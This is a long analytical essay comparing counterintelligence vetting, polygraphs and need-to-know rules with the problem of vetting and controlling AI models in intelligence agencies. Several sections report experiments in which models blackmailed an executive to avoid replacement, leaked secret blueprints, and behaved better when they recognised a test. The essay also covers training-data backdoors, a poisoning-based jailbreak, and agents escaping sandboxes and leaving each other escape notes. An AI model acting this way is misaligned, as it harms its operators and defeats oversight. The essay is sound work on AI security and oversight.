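James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, relentlessly suspected his own colleagues. An article that the CIA later released describes his early conviction that the KGB had for years been running major deception operations against the West. He had also known Philby well in Washington, and Philby's betrayal may explain his later suspicions, although his motives are disputed. After the KGB officer Anatoliy Golitsyn defected in 1961 and told him there was a Soviet mole inside the CIA, Angleton spent years looking for one.

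The search for a mole harmed innocent people and the agency's own work. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Angleton came to suspect virtually every Soviet source the CIA recruited, along with every officer who recruited one. The agency fired some officers without adequate reason and later had to compensate several of them. It held another KGB defector, Yuri Nosenko, in solitary confinement for much of the 1960s because Angleton and others believed Moscow had sent him to mislead them. It later accepted him as genuine. The search found no mole, and according to The Intercept's *How the CIA Writes History* (2016), it paralysed CIA operations in the Soviet Union in the late 1960s.

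William Colby, the agency's director, forced Angleton out in 1974. Angleton's methods then became "paradigmatic of how not to conduct counterintelligence", according to the CIA's *Cunning Passages Contrived Corridors*. The Senate Intelligence Committee believed that the reaction against him effectively undermined the whole counterintelligence function, especially in the Soviet division, where Ames later worked.

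It is debatable how much of the blame belongs to Angleton. He had been gone for just over ten years when Ames first approached the KGB, and a CIA embarrassed by Ames had an interest in blaming a man it had sacked two decades earlier. The committee also blamed the promotion system, which rewarded officers for recruiting sources and not for finding problems with them, so few wanted to work in counterintelligence. That would have weakened vigilance even without Angleton. The two causes probably reinforced each other, because officers who already had a career reason to avoid awkward questions could now cite Angleton against anyone who did ask them.

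Angleton's case is as discouraging as Ames's for the argument about AI. His strong distrust did produce restraint, but he had no good way to tell loyal officers from disloyal ones. Such suspicion makes the work harder without making it safer, and people eventually abandon it. An agency that distrusted every AI model equally, with no way to tell which ones deserved it, could end up dropping its distrust for the same reason.

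### Reform after each scandal

A defender can reply that the agencies learn from their failures. After Ames, Congress gave investigators new access to employees' financial and travel records and required agencies to bring in the FBI early. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Oversight over Intelligence Activities* (1995) calls this the most significant counterintelligence legislation Congress had ever passed. After Hanssen, the FBI created a Security Division and began to polygraph its staff. The insider-threat programmes followed the WikiLeaks disclosures of 2010. Pistillo and colleagues even describe the American handling of human insiders as a success that the government should repeat with AI.

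There is some evidence that the risk of detection deters spies. Ames said after his arrest that he might not have started spying if he had known he would face a polygraph the following year. Hanssen told inspectors that he would never have done it if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. Convicted spies are poor witnesses to their own motives, but these two accounts agree. The stronger counterintelligence effort after 1991 also caught spies at the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency within a few years.

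Reforms tend to stay within the agency that had the scandal. In 1986 a presidential advisory board reviewed the case of Edward Lee Howard, a dismissed CIA officer who had betrayed secrets to Moscow. It found that nobody in the agency's Soviet division had been able to "think the unthinkable", that one of their own might be a spy. The CIA's director, William Casey, demanded change in a furious memorandum, but Ames, who had been selling that division's secrets for a year, kept selling them. After Ames's arrest, managers in the FBI's national security division asked for random polygraphs. The bureau's leaders refused, largely because they feared that the test would wrongly identify honest agents as liars. The polygraph's record made that a reasonable concern, but the refusal left Hanssen untested for another seven years.

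Officials also tend to announce success early. In 2003, on the day the inspectors published their findings on Hanssen, the attorney general said that the FBI had already reformed itself (Justice Department, *Statement of Attorney General Ashcroft Regarding the Inspector General's Report*, 2003). The inspectors had just found that the FBI's case system was still insecure. Four years later they found that security had improved but work remained unfinished, according to Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007).

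Jack Teixeira, a junior airman with a Top Secret clearance and access to compartmented intelligence, maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. In 2022 he began posting secret material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, to a group of friends on Discord, a chat service popular with people who play video games. By then the government had the insider-threat programmes and the post-Snowden controls, and continuous vetting was well under way. Even so, officials seem to have learned of the leak only in April 2023, when the documents spread to larger sites and reporters began to trace them. The FBI arrested him within days, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

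The Air Force's inspector general reported in December 2023 that supervisors had caught Teixeira taking notes on classified intelligence, told him to stop looking at material unrelated to his job, and then caught him looking again. Some supervisors deliberately kept the full details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The unit had also encouraged support staff to attend intelligence briefings to help them understand the purpose of their work, which made it harder for anyone to challenge a technician's need-to-know. The inspector general thought that if any of three people had reported what they knew, the leak would have ended months sooner. The Air Force disciplined fifteen people.

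The reforms had changed a good deal. The need-to-know rules were clear enough for his supervisors to see that he was breaking them, whereas Hanssen's colleagues had managed to act on less. The reforms failed where one member of a unit has to treat another as a possible threat and report him to an outsider.

### Where suspicion fell

When sources began to disappear in 1985, the CIA first suspected that the KGB had broken into its communications, but tests found nothing. Investigators then spent months examining whether a Marine guard had let the KGB into the Moscow embassy. In 1991 a CIA officer abroad reported that the traitor was an employee born in the Soviet Union, and the joint CIA-FBI team rearranged its priorities to pursue him. The officer had probably made the story up to help his career.

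The FBI searched the CIA for a mole who was one of the FBI's own employees. In 1987 an FBI task force reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the bureau, although poor records had made it impossible to establish who had seen the compromised cases. A joint team's 1993 report included a list of about 40 CIA employees who might be responsible, but no comparable list for the FBI. In the later 1990s the bureau pursued an innocent CIA officer and eventually sent the Justice Department a 70-page report naming him as the mole, despite the private doubts of several senior managers. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that before late 2000 the FBI had not opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees in that search. Angleton, who did suspect his own colleagues at the CIA, is the main exception, but even he was working from a defector's hint that the mole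 had a Slavic background.

Security agencies in these cases were very suspicious of foreign services, fairly suspicious of applicants and rival agencies, and much less suspicious of their own staff. This pattern is not enough to support the argument that counterintelligence culture would restrain their trust in AI models. An agency with this habit would question a new AI model closely, especially a foreign one, but relax once the model had passed its tests and staff had come to rely on it.

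Hanssen had few friends at the FBI. A supervisor called him the strangest person he had ever worked with, and his subordinates found him arrogant. He kept his access because nobody was responsible for checking on him, and nobody read the logs that would have exposed him. An AI model could go unchecked for the same reasons, even though it has no personal ties to staff.

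## Whether vetting designed for people works for AI models

Security agencies act on their suspicion of people mainly by vetting them, so an agency that extended this suspicion to AI models would presumably vet them too. American rules mostly don't require this. A June 2026 memo by Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, focuses on the official definitions of an insider. Most of these definitions refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so insider-threat programmes may not cover a model that reads secret cables, even though they cover a cleaner with a building pass.

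In the memo's view, an insider needs only authorised access and the ability to damage national security. Models now have the access. By the time of the memo, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and agents built on it by staff could work with some of the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data. To show that models could also do damage, the memo matches behaviour seen in laboratory research with official categories of harm. Some models have secretly reported their supposed employer to outsiders, which would be a leak if the information were classified. A model that copied itself to another computer might be committing theft.

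Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and add controls that would still work if a bad model got past both. They also want a list of behaviours that disqualify a model from access, and a procedure for containing it, withdrawing its permissions and formally reviewing the case, which would amount to adjudication for models. They make a good case that the rules leave a gap, but their claim that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people is harder to accept on laboratory evidence. Apollo would also be an obvious candidate to do the testing it recommends.

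An official already has to grant each AI system an authority to operate. But Graves notes that test staff ask whether a system performs as specified, and cybersecurity staff ask whether an outsider has broken in. Nobody has the job of asking whether a particular model can still be trusted with its particular access. The definition would be easy to change, and Martin and Mercer did so in their 2025 commentary for RUSI by replacing "person" with "entity". The harder question is whether the checks that follow would find anything when the subject is a model.

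### Background checks and training data

An investigator vetting an analyst compares the analyst's own account with records that other people keep. Martin and Mercer looked for equivalents of these checks for AI models, and they accept that none applies directly. Their nearest equivalent to a CV is the model card, in which the developer describes the model's purpose and test results. The country where the developer trained the model stands in for nationality and education, and the training data stands in for an applicant's associates. A model could have a criminal record if a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute kept a register of wrongdoing by AI systems.

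Almost all of this evidence comes from the seller, which weakens it. A model has no former landlord or old colleague for the investigator to interview. It also has no debts, drinking habits or relatives abroad, so several of the thirteen criteria that adjudicators use for people cannot be applied to a model. Losing these checks is serious, because bank records did more than anything else to expose Ames.

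Training data is the most promising place to look, since a model's dispositions come from it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) traces blackmail by the company's models largely to their initial training on existing text. Later safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat and had not corrected the tendency for work with tools. Graves reports that the company suspected the models had absorbed decades of fiction about machines that resist being switched off. A background check could therefore have usefully examined whether the developer had trained the model for the kind of job it was about to get.

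Background checks are much less useful against deliberate tampering. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank IAPS, cites work in which Anthropic researchers planted a backdoor with only 250 malicious documents, whether the model had 600 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or 13 billion. The leading models are probably far larger, so the result may not hold for them. If it does, the poisoned share of the training data shrinks as the data grows, and an investigator who reads a sample will almost certainly miss it. Working alone, a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator similarly put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety rules.

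### The arithmetic of the polygraph

Agencies also question applicants, some with a polygraph. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the test was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. Its best-known argument is that when spies are rare, an imperfect test sensitive enough to catch most of them will also flag far more innocent people, and this applies to any such test for rare traitors.

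The Council imagined an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This means that a randomly chosen spy will produce a more suspicious reading than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times in ten. The Council thought real polygraphs would do worse. The example also assumes that none of the spies has learned to beat the test, as the National Academies (2002) noted in announcing the findings. The agency can choose how suspicious a reading must be to count as a failure.

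| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Chance that a person who fails is a spy | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | about 1 in 200 | 2 |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | about 1 in 20 | 8 |

The Council's figures are consistent, and each setting accounts for all 10 spies and all 9,990 loyal employees. If the readings follow bell curves, an index of 0.90 implies roughly 1,660 false alarms at the sensitive setting and 40 at the strict one, close to the Council's numbers. The sensitive test wrongly flags only 16 per cent of loyal staff, but there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, so false alarms far outnumber real ones. The strict test misses eight of the ten spies. It classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but declaring everyone loyal without a test would be correct for 99.9 per cent.

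The Council accepted that polygraphs might still deter some people and draw confessions from others. It warned that too much faith in the test could lead agencies to relax their other checks, as the CIA did with Ames. The Energy Department, whose screening the Council had examined, stopped testing employees without a specific cause in October 2006. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the number of employees covered by the programme fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500.

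### Testing how a model behaves

The closest equivalent to a polygraph for an AI model is a test that tempts it to misbehave. The best-known example is a 2025 experiment in which Claude, managing a fictional company's email, threatened an executive who planned to shut it down. According to Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, the researchers varied whether the company was about to replace the model and whether the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction. They ran each version 100 times on each of 16 models.

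When the models faced both a conflict of goals and a threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 and its older GPT-4o in 15. In another scenario, the model worked for a military contractor, and a supposed rival company asked it for secret blueprints. With a conflict of goals but no threat of replacement, all 16 models leaked the blueprints, in anywhere from 4 to all 100 runs. When the researchers removed both pressures, no model blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked once.

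These rates don't show how often models would misbehave in an ordinary office. The researchers removed the honest options and refined the prompts until two of Anthropic's own models misbehaved, and Anthropic said it had not seen such conduct in real use. But an agency that had tested the models only in the calm version of the test would have cleared nearly all of them. People also behave differently under pressure, and Ames first approached the KGB when he was worried about debt. An investigator can look up an employee's debts, but the pressure on a model comes from its instructions and from what it reads while working. An agency therefore has to vet the job as well as the model, which supports Apollo's advice to test each model in its own setting.

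A model may also behave better when it appears to recognise a test. In a further experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it said it was in a test. Anthropic cautions that these statements may not reflect what drives the model's behaviour.

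Newer Claude models do much better. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Haiku 4.5 and every Claude model since have scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But Anthropic withheld Haiku 4.5's full results for this group of tests because the model had repeatedly remarked that it was being tested, according to the document published with the model and quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Haiku 4.5 can't have read about the blackmail test in its initial training, which Anthropic says took place before the test became public, so the scenarios themselves must have looked artificial. Later models may also have read about the test.

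Anthropic's account of how it improved the scores also suggests that coaching a model for a test can raise its score without making it behave as well elsewhere. The researchers first trained a model on examples of good conduct in scenes very like the test, which only cut its rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding the model's reasons for behaving well cut it to 3 per cent. They got the same result with far less data by training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas, and that training seemed to carry over better to unfamiliar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial scenes resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

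All these figures come from Anthropic, which makes the models and concedes that its auditing cannot yet rule out cases in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. Few employers publish anything comparable about their staff, but an agency could not reasonably treat a perfect score as a security clearance.

### One model in 10,000 posts

The polygraph calculation changes when one model does everybody's job. Suppose that the agency fills its 10,000 posts with copies of a single model, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is untrustworthy, and that a test for this has the same error rates as the polygraph at its sensitive setting. With human staff, two spies get through. With the model, the chance that it is untrustworthy and passes is 1 in 5,000, but if that happens, all 10,000 posts are compromised. The average is two compromised posts in either case. The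 agency with human staff will nearly always have a few traitors, which agencies have survived before. The agency with one model will nearly always have none, but if the model is untrustworthy, no other staff could raise the alarm, because they would all be copies of it.

In return, a false alarm now leads to one investigation instead of 1,598, so the agency can use the sensitive setting. It can also reach far more certainty than a polygraph examiner can, because it can repeat the test on fresh copies that have no memory of earlier runs. At the sensitive setting, each failure multiplies the odds that the model is bad by 5 (80 per cent divided by 16), and each pass multiplies them by about 0.24 (20 per cent divided by 84). Eight failures in ten runs would therefore raise the probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 96 per cent, while two failures in ten would lower it to less than 1 in 3 million.

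Repeating a test helps only if the errors in each run are independent, and with AI models they may not be. If something in the test lets one copy of a model recognize it as a test, every copy may recognize it, and the agency will get the same wrong answer each time. Varying the scenarios helps only to the extent that testers can make them look real.

The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 is also much harder to defend for models. The Council could presume that spies were rare, but Martin and Mercer point out that no comparable body of knowledge exists about how AI systems behave. If an agency thought a model equally likely to be sound or unsound, a model that passed one test would still have a 19 per cent chance of being unsound.

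Copies of the same model can behave differently. GPT-4o blackmailed an executive in 15 of 100 runs with the same prompt. It is more useful to ask how often a model will misbehave under given conditions than whether it is loyal. A model that misbehaved in 1 per cent of posts would cause about 100 incidents across 10,000 posts. A hundred test runs would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing that tendency. The agency would need about 300 clean runs to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent, which is feasible with a model but not with a person.

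### Reinvestigation after an update

Graves argues that agencies should periodically reinvestigate models as they do cleared officers. They would recheck a model when its developer changes the training, laboratories discover a new kind of failure, the threat from adversaries changes, or the model gets a different mission. The comparison with people holds best for reinvestigation, which is easier with models in one respect. A model's weights, the numbers that define it, stay the same unless somebody alters them, so an agency running its own copy knows when a new check is due.

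A model's behaviour and access can change even when its weights do not. Martin and Mercer describe "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers keep adjusting a model's instructions until it behaves differently. They also warn that models, like long-serving staff, may collect access rights that nobody cancels. Checking only new versions of the model would miss both problems. Continuous vetting of people relies heavily on police and financial records from outside the agency, while most of the evidence about a model at work will be in the agency's own logs.

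Vetting may also be too slow for AI models. Claude 4 was Anthropic's newest family when the company published the blackmail experiment in 2025, and by mid-2026 Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had followed. If clearing a model took as long as it does for many new analysts, the model might be out of date by the time it was put to use. An analyst who returns from a training course is still the same person, but a new version of a model may share little with the old one except a name, so it is unclear how much of the old vetting record should carry over.

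### Punishment

Vetting and monitoring also protect secrets by making people afraid of getting caught, as Ames and Hanssen both suggested after their arrests. The National Research Council thought that much of the polygraph's value lay in deterrence, which depends on staff believing that the test works.

It is hard to say what would deter a model. An agency cannot imprison it or take away its pension. The agency can replace it, but in Anthropic's experiment the threat of replacement was one of the triggers for the blackmail. In one version, the model had no conflict with the company and its successor would have exactly the same goals. Nine of the 16 models still resorted to blackmail in at least a quarter of runs, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 86 per cent of its runs. Four models never did. The CIA had a similar experience with a person when Edward Lee Howard betrayed its secrets to Moscow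 after it dismissed him.

Forbidding the conduct worked better than threatening the model, but it often failed. When the researchers added instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information, Opus 4's blackmail fell from 96 to 37 per cent of runs and its leaking from 96 to 75 per cent. That rate of leaking would be unacceptable among analysts bound by non-disclosure agreements.

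Martin and Mercer would use deterrence against the people behind a model. An agency would try to persuade hostile states that it would detect and expose any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider. That might discourage a foreign service, but it does nothing about a model that causes harm without anyone having planted or manipulated it. Martin and Mercer also note that there is no agreement about who should be accountable when an AI system does harm. An agency could still hold its own officials responsible, as the Air Force did when it disciplined fifteen people over Teixeira, and that might make them more careful about which models they approve.

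Developers can also retrain a model in a way that no employer can retrain a person. For models, this correction may replace much of the deterrence that fear provides with people. Anthropic's results suggest that retraining can work if the model learns more than how to pass the test.

### Watching a model at work

Graves's main proposal is a new kind of official, the AI counterintelligence officer. This person would work for the agency, not the vendor, and would have a clearance, a background in counterintelligence and enough technical knowledge to follow the work of model auditors. Each day, the officer would start by reviewing which AI agents had accessed which datasets and which reports they had helped produce. The officer would also check whether an agent behaved differently in high-stakes work than in routine work, and whether its visible answers matched what inspection tools showed of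 its internal activity. Most anomalies would be innocent. If a model later proved unreliable, the agency could use the records of these reviews to find every judgment the model had influenced.

Graves worries less about theft than about a model that, in deciding what to summarise and what to leave out, builds a mistaken assumption into an analyst's morning brief before the analyst has seen any evidence. Israeli intelligence made such an assumption before the war of October 1973. It discounted reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations because it assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had achieved air superiority. If every office uses the same model, they could all receive the same distortion and take their agreement for confirmation.

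Graves's proposal would directly address one cause of the Hanssen disaster by making it somebody's job to read the logs. But the officer would have to know what suspicious behaviour looks like in a model. Martin and Mercer say that personnel security specialists still struggle to find reliable early signs of betrayal in people, and that far less is known about models. They also give reasons why an AI insider might be harder to spot than a human one. It works faster and can analyse far more information. Its training data may include every published insider case, presumably with accounts of how each spy was caught. People already find its behaviour strange, so they may not notice a new kind of strangeness. A model that is nearly always right may also earn so much trust that nobody checks the one harmful answer.

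These reasons are plausible but untested. In their January 2025 commentary, Martin and Mercer wrote that AI insiders would be harder to find, but by October they said only that this might be true. The later wording is better supported, because their short list of known cases consists mostly of laboratory experiments. It also includes an incident in which a small robot persuaded a dozen larger ones to leave a Shanghai showroom.

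The strongest reply to them is that researchers can inspect a model in ways they cannot inspect a colleague. Graves notes that they can study a model's training data, probe its weights, pause it, copy it and question the copies. When Anthropic applied its translation tool to Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, the results suggested that both models suspected they were being tested more often than their written answers showed. Graves concludes that an agency that could inspect a model but chose not to would find that choice hard to defend later. But Anthropic built the tool and has reported results for its own models. An agency that bought a model from another company, or had no access to the weights, might be able to examine only the outputs. How much an agency can inspect will depend largely on what it negotiates with the vendor.

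Martin and Mercer also suggest having models from different vendors check one another's work, as colleagues sometimes notice and report each other's behaviour. This would reduce the danger of filling every post with the same model but not remove it, because models from several competing companies misbehaved in similar ways in Anthropic's tests.

### A planted backdoor and a model that went wrong in training

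Counterintelligence officers usually look for a relationship between a spy and a foreign service, which wants something that he has to find a way to deliver. A backdoor fits this pattern well, and Banerjee and Aarne compare a subverted model to a sleeper agent. In their imagined case, set in 2028, Chinese operatives steal engineers' passwords at an American AI company and learn how it filters its training data. They then fill public code repositories with poisoned examples that will pass the filter. The resulting model writes subtly flawed code when it detects signs of American software, and a second trigger could keep it dormant while the company tests it. Nobody discovers the problem for nine months.

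An operation like this would be hard to detect by testing the model, but it would involve many people. Officers would have to approve it, hackers would have to carry it out, and somebody would keep a record of the triggers. American intelligence might learn of it from a source in Beijing without examining the model, much as the FBI learned about Hanssen from a Russian. The agencies know how to recruit such sources, and their researchers have also studied technical ways of finding backdoors.

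A model that became misaligned in training has no handler, sends no messages that anyone could intercept, and appears in no foreign service's files. Its developer may not know it is misaligned. The closest human equivalents are insiders who acted without a foreign recruiter, such as Snowden and Teixeira, and in both cases the secrets were already spreading before anyone stopped the leak. Investigators could at least interview their supervisors and colleagues, whereas the evidence about a misaligned model is in its behaviour and its weights.

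The two dangers can also combine. In the blueprint test, the models leaked even though they had no proof that the request came from a real company. A hostile service might not need to plant anything if it could find a model already willing to leak and write to it under a convincing name. Counterintelligence officers would then have a correspondence to find.

Vetting AI models by country of origin would do little against misalignment. In the version of Anthropic's test with both pressures, Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, blackmailed the executive in 9 runs out of 100, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96. In the blueprint test Qwen3 leaked more often, in 76 runs to Opus 4's 57. The comparison is unfair to Claude because the researchers had refined the scenarios using Anthropic's own models. Even so, an agency would have learned very little from the models' countries of origin about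 which was more likely to act against its user.

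## Need-to-know rules applied to AI agents

Vetting and monitoring protect secrets only if they expose the person or model that would betray them. Need-to-know reduces the loss even when they fail, because a traitor can give away only what he can reach. Few compartments limited what the Vault 7 thief could reach. If the CIA had split its Soviet cases among several people, Ames would have betrayed fewer of them, even if the polygraph had still failed to expose him.

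An agency can apply the same need-to-know rule to a model whose reasoning nobody can read. Even if it never learns whether the model is misaligned, it can keep a model that drafts travel summaries away from the names of foreign agents. Restricting access this way isn't an accusation, since officers already withhold documents from colleagues they like. An official can therefore narrow a model's access without first convincing a superior that the model is dangerous. Of all the agencies' habits, this one should carry over from people to AI most easily, because it doesn't require anyone to be suspicious.

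Need-to-know rules limit what an agent can read, and therefore what it can leak, but they do much less to prevent distortion. An agent confined to one compartment can still leave an inconvenient report out of a summary, and the summary's readers will have little information from outside the compartment to check it against.

### Rules for people and rules for computers

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets conditions for access to classified information that apply to "a person". An AI agent cannot sign the required non-disclosure agreement, and no adjudicator has found one eligible for access. A separate clause requires agencies to run computer systems that keep out unauthorised persons. Read literally, the order treats a model on a secret network as part of such a system. An analyst who asks the model a question must have a need to know the answer, but the access conditions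 don't require the model to have a need to know the thousand files it reads to produce that answer.

An agency could give an agent only the permissions of whoever it is working for at that moment. This would limit exposure, but less than it appears to. Managers who admit an analyst to a compartment holding 50,000 reports have never expected her to read them all, whereas an agent might do so overnight. To keep exposure at the old level, the agency would have to restrict the agent's access to material relevant to the question it is answering.

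### One agent and two compartments

Suppose our analyst, who studies Iranian missiles, belongs to a compartment that protects an engineer inside a missile plant. The engineer reports that the plant has built forty missiles but cannot finish them until guidance units arrive from abroad. A colleague who studies smuggling belongs to a compartment that protects a tap on a shipping firm's telephones. On the tap, two managers worry about a crate of "medical equipment" due on the 14th. Neither analyst may see the other's reports. The agency then buys an AI agent to summarise reports for both of them.

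If the agent reads both compartments, it can conclude that the forty missiles may be ready soon after the 14th, but it cannot properly tell either analyst. Under the secrecy order, a summary of classified documents must carry the markings of its sources. This one would carry the markings of both compartments, and each analyst has been admitted to only one. The order also requires whoever applies the markings to be identifiable by name and position, or by a personal identifier. Presumably the analyst who asked for the summary would have to put her name to it, and so vouch for the markings of sources she isn't allowed to read.

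The agency might tell the agent to treat the shipping reports as background and keep them out of the analyst's summary, but this is hard to do. Without the tap, the agent would write that nobody knows when the missiles will be ready, whereas with it the agent might write "probably by mid-month", and an alert reader would infer that somebody is watching the deliveries. If she asked where the date came from and the agent declined to answer, the refusal would confirm that there was a secret. If she were a spy, the date alone could lead Tehran to ask who knew about the crate.

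A summary is sure to give nothing away only if the agent would have written the same one without reading the shipping reports. Computer scientists call this condition non-interference. But a summary that meets it gains nothing from the extra access, so for a reader cleared for only one compartment, letting the agent read the other either leaks information or doesn't help. The agency could test for leaks by running the agent with and without the reports and comparing the results. But a language model tends to word its answers differently from one run to the next, so testers would need many runs to notice a small shift in confidence. Withholding the reports is easier and more reliable.

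That means running two instances of the agent, each with its own files. Each analyst gets a faster version of what she already had, and the information about the engineer stays separate from the information from the tap. But nobody draws the conclusion about the 14th. The agency is no worse off than before it bought the agent, but it has given up most of what was new about the agent, and an official who has just paid for it is likely to notice.

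A third instance could read both compartments and report only to a manager cleared for both. She could then tell our analyst that another source expects the parts in mid-month, after considering who in Iran might hear of it. This recovers much of the value of connecting the two compartments, but it takes up the manager's time and creates one instance that could do serious damage. It also scales badly. Twenty compartments make 190 pairs, far too many for each to have its own instance and manager, and no pair would reveal a connection that depended on three compartments. One instance reading all twenty might find every connection, but it would remove the separation that the compartments were meant to provide.

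### Copies of the same model

If a model is misaligned in one compartment, its copies in other compartments are probably misaligned too, whereas one spy doesn't make the other analysts less loyal. The agency therefore could not assume, as it usually can with spies, that it would lose the secrets of only a compartment or two. Separation still helps because each copy would have to find its own way of getting material out, and none could combine what the others had read. A hostile instruction hidden in one compartment's files would also reach only the copy that reads them.

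In one respect, an agent is easier to remove from a compartment than a person. An analyst who changes jobs leaves with the secrets in her head, and the agency has to rely on her signed agreement not to disclose them. If nobody has trained the model on the material, staff can erase everything the agent retains by deleting its working memory and logs. Training leaves traces of the text in the weights and in every later copy of them, and security officers cannot reliably find those traces. An agency that trains a model on one compartment's reports therefore risks releasing them wherever the model runs.

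### "Need to share" after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans came to believe that keeping information separate had led to deaths. The 9/11 Commission, which reported in 2004, found that the National Security Agency had held information that would have helped to identify Nawaf al-Hazmi, later one of the hijackers, in January 2000. Other agencies could have obtained it by asking, but none did. In other cases, agencies distributed a report only through a compartmented channel, or someone asked for information and the rules forbade sharing it.

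The commission objected that need-to-know assumes officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The missile example has the same problem, because nobody could have known that a smuggling analyst held the date until somebody read both sets of reports. The commission also blamed incentives, since officials risked prosecution or losing their jobs for sharing too much, but nobody punished them for sharing too little. It wanted agencies to replace need-to-know with a "need-to-share" culture.

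The 9/11 Commission Report proposed a way to share intelligence without abolishing secrecy, and it would suit AI agents rather well. Agencies would write each report in its most shareable form and keep the sources and methods separate. Users could search across agencies and ask for more detail, and each request would leave an audit trail. The system would control access to each piece of data rather than to the whole network. An analyst's agent might then find a line saying that parts were due in mid-month without gaining access to the telephone tap behind it.

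A 2004 reform law created the post of Director of National Intelligence and ordered the government to build a system for sharing information about terrorism, as the Center for Public Integrity recounts. WikiLeaks later published more than 600,000 classified Pentagon documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Obama's insider-threat order followed in 2011, seven years after the commission had proposed audit trails. Access seems to have widened well before the controls meant to accompany it were in place. Agencies now opening their data to AI agents, which copy files faster than an army analyst does, could easily repeat that sequence.

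### The data-sharing orders of 2026

The Secretary of War's January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) authorises the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to order the release of "any DoW data to cleared users with valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines". On paper this preserves need-to-know, since the secrecy order already allows roughly the same people to see a document. That order also directs agencies to make secrets as accessible as possible to people who qualify.

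The January clause shifts the burden of justification from the person requesting data to the person refusing it. Anyone who denies a request from the AI office must justify the denial within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose job is to develop technology. The under secretary must then resolve the matter or pass it up to the deputy secretary. The memo also calls for parallel treatment of intelligence data and lists obstacles to data sharing among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate.

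This reverses the incentive that the commission complained about. The words "consistent with security guidelines" still give a security officer grounds to refuse, and the seven-day rule covers the AI office's requests, not every analyst's. But an officer who refuses must now defend the decision in writing to a senior official who has orders to go faster. The clause also leaves open whether an agent counts as a "user". If the Pentagon treats an agent as part of the user's software, the user's valid purpose could open the files to any agent she is running.

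The president went further in June with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy on AI in national security. It directed the Director of National Intelligence, the director of the National Security Agency, and the heads of the Pentagon and the Energy Department to start "joint AI data and model exchanges, accessible across multiple enclaves". An enclave is a section of a network with its own boundary and security rules. The 120-day deadline passed on 3 October 2026.

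The memorandum does not define these exchanges, and a careful designer could build them much as the commission proposed, with control over each piece of data and a record of each request. Exchanging models is harder to police than exchanging files. A security officer can mark a file, search it and log who opens it. If an office trains a model on its reports and then offers the model to others, some of the reports' contents may be passed along without their markings. The safe course would be to mark the model with every compartment its training data came from, but then hardly anyone would be allowed to use it.

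### Agents on the top-secret network

Edacheril Mathew, the chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, raised the danger on 10 August 2026 at a Tampa conference for people who run intelligence networks. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Intelligence CIOs Warn AI Agents Could Accelerate Cyberattacks*, he noted that roughly 600 organisations connect to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, which carries top-secret intelligence. He said agencies that put AI on such networks need clear boundaries on how autonomous systems can operate, because one system's actions could have cascading effects across the rest.

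Mathew gave the example of incidents at three AI companies in which AI systems under test broke out of their sandboxes (closed testing environments) and passed information to one another. Shrader (2026), in *The Top 5 Insights for Government from DoDIIS 2026*, a write-up for a firm that sells technology to the government, adds that in the case Mathew described, agents left one another notes on how to escape and debated attacking an outside platform. In the two-compartment example, the two instances of an agent are separate only if they have nowhere to leave each other notes, and a network shared by 600 organisations has many shared folders where they could do so.

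Shrader also reports that Mathew outlined a framework that would use the origin of a piece of data to decide which people and machines may see it, with access denied by default. This is good evidence that agencies extend their caution from people to models, because a senior official responsible for secret networks proposed the same kind of access rule for both, and the incidents he used as a warning involved agents acting on their own, with no foreign service behind them. The framework is still only a plan, and the fullest account of it comes from a vendor.

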